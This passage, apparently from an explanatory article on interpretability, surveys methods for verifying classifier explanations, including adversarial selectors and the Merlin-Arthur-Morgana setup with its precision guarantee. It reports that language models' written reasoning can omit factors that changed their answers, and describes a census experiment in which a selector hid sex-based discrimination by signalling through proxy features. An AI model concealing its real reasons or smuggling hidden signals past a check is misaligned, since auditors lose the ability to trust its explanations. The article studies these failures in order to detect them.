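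Reading the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer doesn't solve the problem either. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which this text left out factors that had changed the answer. The paper compares the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard between resets. The words help that person continue, but they may not record all the thinking or mean what an onlooker takes them to mean.

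### Evidence for both labels

To prevent smuggling, Jacovi and Goldberg propose that the classifier label the full text first. A selector then looks for a passage that leads the same classifier to the same label, and the system verifies that it does. The selector can't influence a label that already exists, and accuracy doesn't suffer. The system presents the passage as evidence for the label, not as a summary of everything behind it. But it picked the passage because it supports the label, so a checker should still give it less weight.

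Searching for evidence on both sides makes up for some of that. The next table reuses the invented four-sentence reviews and assumes that every sentence is either praise or a complaint.

| What the search finds | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise and complaints | 75% | 59% | 1.3 to 1 for "positive" |
| Only praise | 24% | 0.2% | 150 to 1 for "positive" |
| Only complaints | 0.8% | 41% | 51 to 1 for "negative" |

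If a two-sided search finds evidence for only one side, the checker can be almost certain of the label. This happens in about a third of these reviews. In the rest, the search finds evidence for both sides, which helps very little, so the checker has to compare the strength of the evidence or read on. With eight sentences, the search finds nothing for one side in only 11% of reviews. A two-sided search is therefore most useful for identifying which texts need a full reading.

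Chang and colleagues built a system that finds evidence for any label by training networks to compete. For the label "positive", one network selects passages from positive reviews, and a second selects passages from negative reviews that look like they came from positive ones. A third network predicts which kind of review each passage came from. The first network does best with passages that the second can't match, so it learns to avoid faint praise of the kind found in any review. This is close to testing how often a text with the other label would contain such a passage.

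The researchers proved that the contest leads to words that are more common under the chosen label, but only for a simplified case in which word order doesn't matter, words occur independently of each other, and the other networks play perfectly. They also tested the system on Amazon reviews in which buyers had listed pros and cons. About 70% of the words it selected for the true label were in the right list, compared with 50% to 55% for the method of Lei and colleagues. For the opposite label, precision was 72% on books and 76% on electronics.

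The system found only 20% of the contrary words for books and 14% for electronics. A checker who sees one mild complaint under "evidence against" could easily assume it is the worst one. There is also little evidence so far that people benefit. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, highlights for both labels did not significantly raise accuracy.

### A second selector that tries to mislead

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, derive a mathematical guarantee from the contest. Their system has three parts, with names borrowed from interactive proof theory. Arthur is a classifier that receives only a selected piece of the input. Merlin selects pieces meant to lead Arthur to the right label, and Morgana selects pieces from the same input meant to lead it to the wrong one. Arthur isn't told which of them selected a piece and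 may answer "don't know".

A code such as "first word for negative, last word for positive" fails here because Morgana can use it too. She would send the last word of a negative review, and Arthur would wrongly label it positive. Training would teach Arthur to answer "don't know" to uninformative words, so Merlin would have to send real evidence.

Developers can measure two error rates on test data. For each class, Arthur is right with Merlin's pieces in at least a share 1 − ε_c of cases (completeness), and Morgana fools it in at most a share ε_s (soundness). The theorem turns these into a lower limit on precision, which here means the average chance that another input containing the same piece has the same label:

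precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − *k* · ε_s / (1 − ε_c + *k* · ε_s / *B*), with *k* = κ/α.

*B* is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. The number α compares Morgana's success with Merlin's, and is 1 if Morgana finds misleading pieces as reliably as Merlin finds good ones. The number κ measures an awkward property of the data, which the researchers illustrate with fourteen pictures:

- In one class, six pictures show a single fish each, and the seventh shows six pieces of fruit.
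- In the other class, six pictures show a single piece of fruit each, and the seventh shows all six fish.

If Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the other, Arthur classifies twelve of the fourteen pictures correctly, and Morgana can exploit only the two crowded ones. Yet each individual fish appears once in each class, so it gives no evidence of the class on its own. κ is 6 in this example. In text, the crowded pictures could correspond to a few long negative reviews that praise everything except the plot.

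This makes a great difference to the guarantee. With equal classes, α = 1 and both error rates at 5%, the formula gives these limits:

| κ | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 6 | 71% |
| 20 | 44% |

With two classes of equal size, a worthless piece has a precision of 50%, so the guarantee in the last row is useless. Nobody can yet measure κ for a realistic dataset. The researchers prove that κ can't exceed the largest number of pieces available in one input, but if the pieces are single sentences from a 300-sentence trial report, that only limits κ to 300. They conjecture that Merlin would find it hard to exploit a high κ, but leave the question open.

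The proof also assumes two classes and one right label for every input, so it doesn't cover many judgments about toxicity. The same sentence rarely appears in two documents, so for text, precision would have to be defined for kinds of passage rather than particular passages. Wäldchen and colleagues say that the theory extends to more abstract features, but their experiments used handwritten digits and census records. On the digits, the measured precision was always above the guaranteed minimum, though that minimum was very loose for small pieces.

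In the census experiment, the system resisted deliberate concealment. The researchers trained Arthur to accept only men, let Merlin reveal one fact about each person, and penalised Merlin for revealing the person's sex. Without Morgana in the training, Merlin sent "education" for men and "working hours" for women, so the discrimination continued but was hidden. When the researchers required at least 90% soundness, Merlin went back to revealing sex. A heavier penalty stopped that, but accuracy then fell to 45%, about the level of guessing, so the discrimination stopped too. The researchers had removed marital status and family relationship from the records. When they left these in, Merlin could use them to signal a person's sex.

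A company could let an outside auditor test its classifier with the auditor's own Morgana, as long as that Morgana is as capable as the company's Merlin. For a single document, a developer could run Morgana on it and display the passage that comes closest to changing the label. In the trial report labelled "low risk", a good search should find the sentence about the unblinded nurse.
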